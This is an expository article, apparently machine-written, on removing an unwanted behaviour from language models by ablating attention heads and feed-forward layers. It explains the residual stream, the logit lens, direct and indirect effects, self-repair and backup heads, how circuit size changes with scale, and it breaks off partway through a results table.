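# Removing a behaviour from a language model by changing attention heads and feed-forward layers together

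## Attention heads, feed-forward layers and what it means to remove a behaviour

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. People who deploy a model sometimes want it to stop doing one thing, such as writing insults or answering A to multiple-choice questions whatever the right answer is. They usually train it further. The alternative is to find the parts of the network that produce the unwanted output and disable or rewrite them, leaving the rest alone. This approach belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field's methods and gaps.

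The two main kinds of working part in a language model are attention heads and feed-forward layers. One behaviour often depends on several of each, so disabling a single part may not remove it. Most experiments that directly compare changing one kind of part with changing both used models with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) or fewer, so their results only suggest what would happen in larger models.

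### How the parts add up

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model that researchers often study because analysing it takes little compute, each vector has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention sub-layer, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward sub-layer (often called an MLP), which transforms each position separately.

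Neither sub-layer overwrites the vector; each adds something to it. If x(l) is the vector at one token position after layer l, then

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the attention output and m(l) the feed-forward output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every component reads from it what earlier components added. After the last layer the model rescales the sum (a step called normalisation) and multiplies it by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix. The result is one score per token in the vocabulary, called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability.

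The attention output breaks down further. Each attention sub-layer consists of several heads working in parallel (GPT-2 Small has 12 in each of its 12 layers), and a(l) is the sum of their outputs. For the token at position i, head h computes

r(h, i) = Σ_j A(h, i, j) · x_j · W_V(h) · W_O(h)

Here A(h, i, j) is the attention weight, the share of head h's attention at position i that goes to position j. The two W matrices determine what information the head reads from position j and how it writes that information into the stream at position i. Standard descriptions of the transformer show the heads' results joined end to end and multiplied once by a large matrix, which makes it harder to see that the layer adds up a separate term from each head. Elhage and colleagues showed that the two forms are mathematically equivalent, so one can delete a single head's term and leave the other heads in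 that layer unchanged.

A feed-forward layer is also a sum. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, wrote it as

m = Σ_n k_n · v_n

with one term for each neuron n. The value vector v_n is fixed once training ends. The coefficient k_n measures how strongly the neuron fires, and it depends on the input. (Attention has "values" of its own, but "value vector" here always means the feed-forward kind.) GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each layer, hence about 36,000 value vectors, of which only a few get large coefficients on any one token.

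### Reading a component as scores over the vocabulary

Every component adds its output to the same vector, which the unembedding matrix turns into logits. We can therefore apply that matrix directly to the output of a single head or neuron to see which tokens' logits that head or neuron raises or lowers, a method called the logit lens. A value vector favours the same tokens for every input, and only the strength of the effect varies.

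One example is the preference for answer A in multiple-choice questions, which Li and Gao (2024) studied in *Anchored Answers* using the four GPT-2 models (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters). On five sets of questions whose right answer was never A, GPT-2 Large still chose A between 97.6% and 100% of the time. When they applied the logit lens to value vector 1541 in layer 34 of that model, the top tokens were "A" with and without a leading space, followed by "An" and "Aires". Whenever the neuron for this vector fires with a positive coefficient, it pushes the prediction towards A.

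Most value vectors are harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for a common theme in the 30 highest-scoring tokens of randomly chosen vectors from GPT-2 Small. The students matched 37% of the tokens to a theme, such as drinks, units of measurement or relative pronouns, compared with 16% for random vectors with similar statistics. They found no theme for the remaining tokens, though Geva and colleagues thought they had missed some.

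*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens failed to give plausible predictions for two openly available model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. This may be because a model can represent the same feature differently at different depths, in which case a table made for the last layer would misread the earlier ones. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* raises a more basic objection. Although the stream is a sum, each term depends on the terms before it through non-linear functions, so adding a vector in layer 5 changes the outputs of all later layers. The architecture alone therefore does not guarantee that a reading taken at a middle layer predicts the final output, and the lens has to be checked in each case.

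### Nodes, edges and three kinds of ablation

To describe disabling parts of a model, researchers represent it as a graph. Each node is a unit of computation, and an edge runs from one node to another that takes its output as input. *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) represents GPT-2 Small with 158 nodes: 144 attention heads, 12 feed-forward layers, the input and the output. The residual stream carries each node's output to every later node, so every pair of nodes has an edge except heads in the same layer, which gives 11,611 edges. A more detailed graph could have a node for every neuron. A circuit is the set of nodes and edges in such a graph that produces a given behaviour.

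Ablation means replacing a component's output during a run so that its normal contribution disappears. There are three common choices of replacement:

- Zero ablation puts a vector of zeros in its place. Example: delete head 8 of layer 10 from the sum above and let the model finish the question.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over some collection of text. Example: give that head the output it has on average over 10,000 web pages.
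- Interchange ablation (also called resampling or patching) puts in the output that the same component had on another input. Example: run "the capital of France is", insert a component's output from "the capital of Italy is", and see whether "Rome" gains on "Paris".

Sharkey and colleagues point out that the last of these reveals only components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Both answers are cities, so a component that contributes the information "the answer is a city" appears to have no effect.

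One can ablate an edge, the connection from one component to a later one, instead of a node. That later component then receives the replacement output, while all others still receive the original. If a head contributes to two behaviours through two different later components, edge ablation can in principle remove one and leave the other intact.

### Direct and indirect effects

A component can change the output in two ways. Its own vector reaches the unembedding matrix and moves the logits, which is its direct effect. It also changes what later components read, and so what they add; that is its indirect effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, took the definitions from the theory of causal inference. Let Y be the score of interest, for instance the logit of A minus the logit of the right letter. Then:

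- total effect = Y with the component replaced and everything later recomputed, minus the original Y;
- direct effect = Y with the component replaced and every other component held at its original output, minus the original Y;
- indirect effect = Y with the component's own output left as it was and the later components given the outputs they have in the ablated run, minus the original Y.

The residual stream makes the total, direct and indirect effects easy to compute. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of heads that continue sequences such as Monday, Tuesday, describes how. Ablating the head and letting the run finish gives the total effect. For the direct effect, the model runs unchanged, then the head's output is subtracted from the stream at the end and the replacement is added. For the indirect effect, the head is ablated during the run, then the replacement is subtracted at the end and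 the original output is added back. The direct and indirect effects on the logits add up to the total effect if the final normalisation factor stays fixed.

In a made-up example, a head in layer 8 adds 3 to A's lead over B. It also makes a neuron in layer 9 fire, which adds another 2. Removing the head therefore lowers the lead by 5, of which 3 is a direct effect and 2 is indirect. The logit lens, applied to the head, shows only the 3 because it measures only direct effects.

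How much this matters depends on where the component sits. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) analyses how the model completes a span of years with a later year. It found that logit-lens readings of individual neurons agreed with measured direct effects except in magnitude. This supports using the lens to gauge direct effects, but not indirect ones. McGrath and colleagues compared the lens with ablation at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and found that the two disagreed at most layers. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) states that the two measures agree for a head if no later component depends on it, because the change in the logit then equals the change in the head's direct effect.

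The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position, so a component can affect the prediction directly only by writing to the stream at that position. A feed-forward neuron that fires on an earlier token, such as the "A" in the list of options, can influence the answer only if an attention head in a later layer carries its contribution forward. The neuron and the head then work in sequence, and a lens applied at the last position shows only the final stage.

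### What counts as removing a behaviour

Li, Davies and Nadeau gave the task a formal definition. They identify a behaviour with a distribution D of inputs paired with continuations, on which the model M has low loss, below some threshold K. Loss is low when the model gives the continuation a high probability, so D is a collection of things the model readily produces. Removing the behaviour means producing a changed model M* such that

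L(M*, D) > K, and

L(M*, D′) ≤ L(M, D′) for every behaviour D′ disjoint from D.

Disjoint means that no example can come from both distributions. Efficacy is success on the first line and specificity is success on the second.

The second line of the definition covers every other behaviour the model has, so nobody can test it in full. In their trial on toxic text from GPT-2 Small, Li and colleagues used loss on held-out web pages as a stand-in. The definition also doesn't address behaviours that partly overlap with the target, which may be the ones a user would miss most. High loss is a weak criterion for success, because a model that answers every multiple-choice question with gibberish fully satisfies the first line.

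For these reasons, a claim that a behaviour has been removed means little unless it specifies the inputs, the score, the components changed and what replaced them. The preference for answer A shows how much the claim depends on each of these choices.

Li and Gao tested only questions whose right answer was not A, because when the right answer is A, a biased model and a knowledgeable one give the same reply. This choice is sensible for measuring the bias, but it leaves questions whose right answer is A as a disjoint behaviour. A model that can no longer answer A at all fails on specificity there, and detecting that failure requires testing those questions separately.

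The score could be how often the model answers A, how often it answers correctly, or how far A's logit exceeds the correct letter's. These measures can give different results. If an intervention cuts the logit gap from 6 to 1, it has removed most of the measured preference for A, but the model still answers A every time.

Li and Gao traced the preference in GPT-2 Small to particular heads (head 1 in layer 8, head 8 in layer 10) and to particular value vectors in layer 9. In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) also found value vectors in Llama-2 7B that favour the letter A whatever the question, and a head that favours whichever option comes first. "We removed the bias" could therefore refer to the preference for the letter A, the preference for the first position, or both, and the two may need different tests. Renaming the options 1 to 4 gives a preference for the letter A nothing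 to act on, but a preference for the first position may well survive.

The effect of an ablation also depends on the replacement value, which is easy to overlook. Zhou and colleagues count a component as biased only if its push towards a label barely varies from question to question. Its average output over multiple-choice questions is therefore almost the same as its output on any one of them, so mean ablation with that average would leave the preference nearly unchanged, as would an interchange with another multiple-choice question. Zero ablation would remove the push. An average over ordinary web text might also remove it, if the component pushes less there.

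### Removing a behaviour and locating a capability

Many of the studies that supply these tools had an aim other than removing a behaviour. McGrath and colleagues studied how a model recalls facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and the greater-than study examined how GPT-2 handles years. Both ablated components to learn what those components do, rather than to produce a model that has lost the ability and kept everything else.

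Finding a circuit for a behaviour and removing the behaviour call for different sets of components. Li and colleagues argue that circuit studies usually test whether a set of edges is sufficient for a behaviour, whereas removal needs edges that are necessary for it. They picture a circuit as a path through the graph from input to output, and removal as a cut across the graph. For example, a model might be able to reach answer A through attention heads alone or through feed-forward neurons alone. A study that finds the route through heads has correctly located a circuit for the behaviour, but disabling that route doesn't remove the behaviour because the other route still works.

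Showing that a component is necessary for a behaviour is not enough either. The early layers that McGrath and colleagues ablated had large total effects, and ablating one might well end the preference for A, but it would probably also damage much of what else the model does with the same text. Researchers who only want to locate a capability have no reason to measure that damage, so the important components they list are only candidates for removal, and the damage from removing each is still unknown.

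## Testing one component first, and why the behaviour often survives

Someone who has settled on the inputs and the score can begin with the cheapest experiment: disable one component at a time and see how far the score moves. In GPT-2 Small a full scan of heads and feed-forward layers takes 156 ablations. For the preference for answer A it would go like this:

1. Run the intact model on every test question and record the score, say the logit of A minus the logit of the right letter.
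2. Replace the output of one component, let everything after it recompute, and record the new score.
3. Restore that component and repeat step 2 with the next one.
4. Rank the components by how far the score fell.

The ranking lists total effects. Within a feed-forward layer, some neurons may raise A while others lower it, so a layer near the top of the list needs a second scan, neuron by neuron.

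A large fall is fairly easy to interpret. It means the preference depended on that component, on these questions and with this replacement. A small fall is ambiguous. The component may have contributed little or nothing to the preference for A. It may have contributed a lot, but a later component made up the difference when it was removed. Or it may have raised the preference for A while also causing a later component to lower it, so that removing the first component removed both effects.

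Researchers call it self-repair when later components partly compensate for the removal of an earlier one. Most of what they know about it comes from studies published between 2022 and 2024. Work from 2025 and 2026 has partly confirmed and partly reinterpreted those findings.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called this task indirect object identification (IOI). Three attention heads, the "name movers", write the correct name into the residual stream at the last position. When the researchers removed all three, the model still answered correctly because other heads took over. The researchers identified eight of these backup heads.

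Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the intact model, the right name led the wrong one by 2.57 logits. Removing the three name movers reduced the lead only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise was keeping the right name ahead, they removed the name movers again but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The lead dropped by a further 0.57.

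Testing one component at a time underestimates the importance of both the name movers and their backups. The name movers look unimportant because the backups compensate when one is removed, while the effect of removing a backup is hidden because the name movers are still working. Gong and colleagues ranked all the heads other than the name movers by the effect of ablating each alone. A true backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

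So someone could correctly identify the three heads that produce an unwanted behaviour, delete all three, and find that nearly nine tenths of the logit lead remains.

### The Hydra effect

After backup heads were identified in one small model, McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in 2023 in a 7-billion-parameter model built to DeepMind's Chinchilla design. They also found that feed-forward layers take part. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

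They tested the model on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact. They ablated each attention layer and each feed-forward layer in turn, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. They then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's original top answer, both with and without the ablation. The compensation for the ablated layer is the sum of the changes in the later layers' contributions.

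In their examples, removing one attention layer made a single later attention layer contribute much more, while the remaining attention layers barely changed. Across the whole set of prompts, later layers restored about 70% of the logit lost by ablating a layer in the middle of the network. A scan that removes one layer at a time would therefore measure an effect of only about 0.3 for an attention layer there that directly adds 1 to the answer's logit. Compensation tracked the loss most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit between the two explained 92% of the variance.

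Another layer taking over accounted for only part of this compensation. McGrath and colleagues also found that late feed-forward layers tend to lower the logit of whichever token has the highest logit. When they removed an attention layer that promoted that token, the feed-forward layers lowered its logit less. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the logit of A and a later feed-forward layer responds by subtracting 1. Removing the attention layer removes both the 3 and the −1, so the logit falls by only 2, even though no other component has taken over. When the ablated attention layer was early in the network, most of the compensation came from later attention layers, but by layer 23 nearly all of it came from feed-forward layers lowering the logit less.

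To remove the behaviour, an attention layer that takes over a disabled component's role should be disabled too, but a feed-forward layer that opposes the unwanted token should be left in place, since disabling it would help any remaining source of that token. The total change in the score isn't enough to distinguish these two kinds of compensation, so a scan needs to measure how each later component's direct effect changes.

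Wang and colleagues had guessed that backups arise from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. The Chinchilla-style model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training may occasionally break components by accident and so reward robustness. Their evidence is limited because it comes from one model and one kind of prompt, and because they removed whole layers, which is a drastic change to a network.

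### Single heads on ordinary text

Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda addressed most of these limits in 2024, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They ablated individual heads, used ordinary text from the models' training data, and covered several families: Pythia models of 160 million to 1 billion parameters, GPT-2 Small and Medium, and Llama-7B. Their measure was

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

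If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Each head's result is an average over the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest, because most heads matter on only a few tokens.

Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, but the repair was incomplete and erratic, varying from head to head and, for the same head, from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the model compensated for more than the head had contributed, and the prediction improved. For one head in Pythia-410M with sizeable direct effects, Rushing and Nanda found no clear relation between the head's direct effect on a token and the change in the prediction when they removed the head. An average near zero in a scan may therefore combine questions on which the behaviour weakened with others on which it strengthened, so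 it helps to keep the result for each question as well as the average.

Repair does not happen for every head either. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that there seemed to be no repair for heads that attend to the previous token or for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. A behaviour that depends on such heads may well disappear after a single ablation.

They were not very worried that self-repair would interfere with finding circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a heavily repaired component usually still stands out in a scan. This is a good argument for using scans to list important components, but it is less reassuring for removing a behaviour, because removing a high-ranking component can still leave most of the behaviour in place.

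Rushing and Nanda also offered a tentative explanation for backup heads, in which many layers each refine the current guess. On this view, a head that performs a task also signals that the task is done. If that head is missing, the signal that the task is needed stays in the residual stream, and a later head responds to it. In support, they fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backup heads began to copy names. They also cited evidence against the explanation, including parts of the IOI circuit that do not seem to have backups in later layers.

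### Neurons that stop pushing back

The feed-forward side of the repair involved individual neurons. Rushing and Nanda use "erasure" for a neuron cancelling part of what an earlier component wrote, and "anti-erasure" for when that component is removed and the neuron cancels less. They ablated one late head in each of four models and measured how much of the head's direct effect each neuron in the final feed-forward layer restored.

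A few neurons restored far more of the lost effect than the rest. In Llama-7B, whose feed-forward layers have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron that contributed most restored at least a tenth of the lost effect in over 40% of cases. But which neurons contributed most varied from token to token. When one head of Pythia-160M was removed, no neuron in the final layer was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens. By one estimate, about 40% of the neurons in that layer changed their output by small amounts that largely cancelled out.

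Rushing and Nanda chose not to give an overall percentage for anti-erasure because small changes in the set-up could shift it a good deal. In practice, it matters more that the neurons involved differ from prompt to prompt, so someone could not find "the neurons that repair head 11" and deal with them once.

### The share that comes from normalisation

Some of the apparent repair comes from normalisation, without any later head or neuron being involved. Before the unembedding step, the model divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length, or norm. GPT-2 does this with LayerNorm, and Llama uses a close relative, RMSNorm. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything still in the stream has a larger effect on the output.

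Suppose a head adds 2 to a logit and all the other components add 6, so the logit is 8. If removing the head shrinks the norm from 10 to 9, the other components' contribution rises to 6 × 10/9 = 6.67, and the logit falls by 1.33 instead of 2. This offsets a third of the head's effect, even though no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda derived the general formula. With S the scaling factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it,

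change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect.

In the illustration this gives 0.111 × 8 + 1.111 × (−2) = 0.89 − 2.22 = −1.33, as before. The first term is the boost to everything already there.

They checked the direction of the effect on a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M. On the tokens where the head mattered most, the scaling factor shrank in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output on another text, in 99% when they used its average output, and in every case when they used zeros. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head had been promoting it. In Pythia models the last attention layer and the last feed-forward layer run in parallel, so only normalisation comes after such a head, and it must have caused the rise.

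Their overall figure for normalisation is about 30% of the head's direct effect, although the paper sometimes presents it as a share of the self-repair. To calculate it, they limited the value on each token to between 0 and 100%, because the raw ratios included extreme values. They describe the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than a precise measurement.

How much this matters for removal depends on how the removal is scored. The final rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor (leaving aside a fixed offset in some models), so it cannot change which answer comes first. Suppose that in the illustration the 8 belongs to answer A, and answer B has a logit of 7 to which the head adds nothing. Removing the head leaves A at 6.67 and raises B to 7.78. A's logit has partly recovered, but the model now answers B, and by a slightly wider margin than it would have without the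 rescaling. The repair is therefore visible only when scoring a single logit rather than the answer. Normalisation at the input of later layers, by contrast, can change what those layers compute.

### Repair, or the release of a standing opposition

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clean explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does. They propose that certain components always oppose an earlier component, in proportion to the strength of its contribution, and that ablation removes what they were opposing. On this account, nothing in the model reacts to damage.

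Their evidence comes from four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two feed-forward neurons that accounted for somewhat more than half of the verdict. They set each neuron to several values between its normal activation and its activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, rather than simply deleting it. At each setting, they measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict.

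Ahmad and colleagues found that each unit's contribution changed approximately in a straight line as the intervention grew stronger, whereas the contribution of a true backup, which switches on when something breaks, should stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 units, 68 responded reliably, 52 against the direction of the core neurons and 16 with it. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the contribution at settings in between reasonably well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. In Gemma-2-9B, one later neuron went from working against the correct verdict (−2.1) to supporting it (+3.9) as the intervention grew stronger.

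This partly conflicts with the picture of dormant backup heads that Gong and colleagues start from, but their own measurements fit a graded response quite well. The backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and their contribution grew steadily as more name movers were removed. When Ahmad and colleagues applied their method to the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, all seven in the compensating direction. The other three did not, so the law has exceptions even in this circuit.

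If the straight-line account is right, self-repair has no threshold, so weakening a component gently would not avoid it. Halving the component's output would trigger about half of the compensation. But Ahmad and colleagues studied one task with a one-word answer, and they chose the 81 units because those units write words related to truth and falsity. The ratio of 52 to 16 is therefore weak evidence about components in general, and the model, at 9 billion parameters, is small by current standards.

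Components also oppose each other in unablated models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, each layer tended to add a vector that partly reversed the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. The feed-forward layers did most of the reversing, and they partly reversed both the preceding attention layer's output and the preceding feed-forward layer's.

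Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's contribution to the next layer's input up and down. The next layer's output opposed the contribution more when they raised it and less when they lowered it, again roughly linearly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output often pointed in the missing direction, most strongly in the early layers. This looks like self-repair, but they caution that full removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the compensation may have a separate cause. This opposing correction was absent in GPT-2, the model in which researchers first found backup heads, so it can't be the source of all self-repair.

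In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), Donald Ye studied ten transformers that had learned to sort, each from a different random starting point. Ablating components from a chosen group one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating the whole group lowered it by 43.8. In one of the ten models, the single ablations slightly improved accuracy on average, but ablating the group together removed all 73 points of it. Sorting is a toy task, but these results show that a single-component scan can completely miss a group of components that matters.

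*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one name-mover head increased as a model trained on more IOI sentences. The paper describes this investigation as preliminary and suggests that the training may have produced more backup heads. If so, a scan made before fine-tuning may be out of date afterwards.

### Could the repair be an artefact of ablation?

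A serious objection to much of this evidence is that ablation may put a model in a state that no input text could produce, and in which it was never trained to behave sensibly. Rushing and Nanda raised this objection themselves. They first assumed that self-repair served a purpose, then found that part of it was a by-product of normalisation, and they warned that more of it might be an equally uninteresting side effect. Several later experiments help to judge how much of the self-repair is a side effect.

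Gong and colleagues tested the normalisation explanation by repeating their IOI ablations with every normalisation factor frozen at its value from the intact run. The eight backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their importance and stood out from the other heads even more clearly than before. Ahmad and colleagues similarly found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked in their true-or-false task. This does not straightforwardly contradict the earlier 30%, because the two figures are shares of different things, and because swapping a neuron's activation for the one from an opposite statement does not necessarily shorten the residual stream as deleting a head does.

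Gong and colleagues tested whether any disturbance of similar size would activate the same backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal damaged the task and changed the output. Removing these sets did not activate the known backups. When heads were ranked by how much their importance grew, a backup ranked above another head only 40% of the time, compared with 94% when the name movers were removed. The response therefore depended on which heads were removed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

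*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) uses a more general control of this kind, though for image classifiers rather than language models. Replacing a component's output with its average shifts the residual stream by some vector. The control instead adds the same vector with its entries shuffled, which disturbs the model by the same amount in the same place but no longer reflects what the component computed. If both changes do the same damage, the ablation has mostly measured how sensitive the model is to any disturbance at that point.

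In DeiT-Small, a standard vision transformer, real ablations reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled ones did, but in the smallest MambaVision model, which mixes attention with another kind of layer, the average difference was close to zero. A single-component scan of that MambaVision model would have ranked its parts largely by position. However, when Kousar and Zia removed all the MambaVision components of one type together, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single effects, far more than shuffled disturbances of the same size produced. The control is not specific to images, and adding it to a scan of a language model would take one or a few extra runs per component.

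These experiments make it hard to dismiss self-repair as an artefact, at least for the IOI circuit, where it has been checked most thoroughly. The evidence from outside that circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their ranking of heads with a direct measure of how much repair each head carried, in twelve cases covering four mechanisms. The two agreed in direction in eleven cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The study also considered only attention heads, so it doesn't show how much feed-forward neurons contribute in the same cases.

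The objection also matters less for removal than for explanation. A researcher who wants to know what a head normally does has good reason to worry that ablation makes the model operate under conditions that never normally occur. But a model deployed with that head disabled always runs under those conditions. If it still answers A, the behaviour has survived, whether because of a genuine backup or a numerical accident.

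## Whether larger models need wider interventions

Many people expect that editing one component becomes less adequate as models grow. If disabling two heads removed a preference for answer A from GPT-2 Small, a model a hundred times larger would need a much longer list. This expectation combines three separate claims:

- More components take part. If 15 of a small model's 150 components produce the behaviour, perhaps 100 of a large model's 1,000 do.
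- A larger share takes part, say 300 of the 1,000.
- The share stays the same but there is more backup, so removing half of those components weakens the behaviour less than it would in the small model.

A longer list of components mainly takes more computing time to find. If the list makes up a larger share of the model, changing those components is more likely to affect other behaviours, because they do other work too. When more components can compensate for one that is removed, tests of single components are less informative.

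### How many components take part

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on the number of components involved, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They studied the Pythia models, all trained on the same dataset, on four simple tasks: IOI, greater-than, making a verb agree with its subject, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. They treated attention heads and whole feed-forward layers as nodes. For each model from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they estimated how much corrupting each edge between nodes would change the output, then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring edges that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

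Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of nodes in the circuit was 0.9 for the greater-than task, 0.72 for indirect object identification (IOI) and verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. These correlations rest on only six Pythia models, so the lower ones could easily be due to chance. The node counts are also averaged over all of training, including early stages when a model could not yet do the task and its "circuit" meant little.

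This moderately supports the claim that larger models use more components for the task, but it doesn't show that they use a larger share of their components. Pythia-160M has 156 heads and feed-forward layers in total and Pythia-2.8B has 1,056, so a circuit could grow fivefold and still be a smaller fraction of the model. The method is also poorly suited to measuring backup, because a set of components can be sufficient for the task without including the backup heads.

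*Forbidden Facts* (2023) tested much larger models and found that the width of the intervention needed did not grow with model size. It studied the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat, which Meta trained to follow instructions. The prompts asked for a fact, such as the state the Golden Gate Bridge is in, while forbidding one word. Forbidding the correct answer lowered the odds of the model giving it by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, compared with forbidding an incorrect one.

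To find the components responsible, the researchers took each component's output from the prompt that forbade the right answer and inserted it into a run on the prompt that forbade a wrong one. They ranked the components by how far this lowered the odds of the right answer through the component's direct effect, then counted how many they needed to reproduce the full suppression. The count was 35 in the 7B model (28 heads and 7 feed-forward layers, out of 1,057 components), 36 in the 13B model and 34 in the 70B model. The researchers said the 70B circuit was not obviously larger. The 70B model has 80 layers of 64 heads, or about 5,200 components counted the same way, so the circuit's share of components fell from 3.3% in the 7B model to about 0.7%.

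These counts cover only the components that write the suppression straight to the output. Larger models could have more of the earlier components that detect the forbidden word, and the counts would not show it. The experiment also reproduced a behaviour by adding components and did not remove any, so it couldn't reveal backups. The counts also depend on details of the analysis. An earlier version of *Forbidden Facts* counted 41 components in the same 7B model, a difference of six, which is three times the spread between the three model sizes.

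Weak evidence suggests that the larger model's mechanism was also tidier. In the 7B model, some of the suppressing heads made whatever word they attended to less likely, and the researchers used this to write prompts in which a harmless extra phrase made the model give a wrong answer. They found no such prompt for the 70B model, but that model was also much harder to experiment on.

### The same roles in different heads

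Larger models may use the same kinds of component even if the number of components changes. Tigges and colleagues found much the same procedure for IOI in every Pythia model they examined from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Some heads stop the name movers from attending to the repeated name, and others lower that name's logit. At the last step, the heads that act on the output accounted for more than 70% of the effect, and the measures for earlier steps were generally above 50%. However, the 160M circuit lacked the heads that detect duplicate tokens in larger models.

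Someone who has worked out how a small model produces a behaviour therefore has some idea of what to look for in a larger one, at least for tasks this simple. They still won't know which heads to change in the larger model, or how many. Roles can move between heads even within one model during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over the role, and performance on the task did not drop.

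*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) is closer to the answer-A example. It examined how the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla gets from the text of the right answer to the letter of that option. The standard tools still worked at that size, and the researchers used them to find a small set of heads and feed-forward layers that act on the output. Some of these heads partly represented an option's place in the list ("the Nth item"), but this explanation only partly held when the researchers replaced the letters with random labels. An edit designed around A, B, C and D might therefore have a different effect on questions with other labels.

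This result, like the forbidden-facts counts, is about the output end of the model. The two studies make it plausible that a 70B model uses only a few dozen components for the last step of a simple task, but neither shows that disabling those components would remove the behaviour.

### Five induction heads and the heads around them

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removed components from models of different sizes. (This is Richard Wang, not the Kevin Wang who traced the IOI circuit.) The behaviour was in-context copying, which induction heads carry out. Each prompt was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of it. A model can predict the tokens only in the second block, by copying them from the first. Wang's score, the induction gain, is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. For GPT-2 Small it was 12.61 − 0.21 =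 12.40 nats, the unit of loss when using natural logarithms.

Wang chose which heads to ablate in two ways. The first was to take the five heads in each model that attended most strongly to the token to be copied. The second used only the model's weights. If W is the matrix with which one component writes to the residual stream and R the matrix with which a later one reads from it, their coupling is

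C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 when the reader receives nothing of what the writer writes, and it rises towards 1 as the two line up. Wang linked the heads with unusually high coupling, divided the resulting network into communities, and ablated the community that held most of the five induction heads. Every ablation was a mean ablation.

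The last four columns give the percentage of the induction gain that each ablation destroyed. The figures for random sets are medians of five draws.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Random set, matched by layer | Random set from outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 30 of 144 | 60.8 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
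| GPT-2 Large | 184 of 720 | 3.6 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
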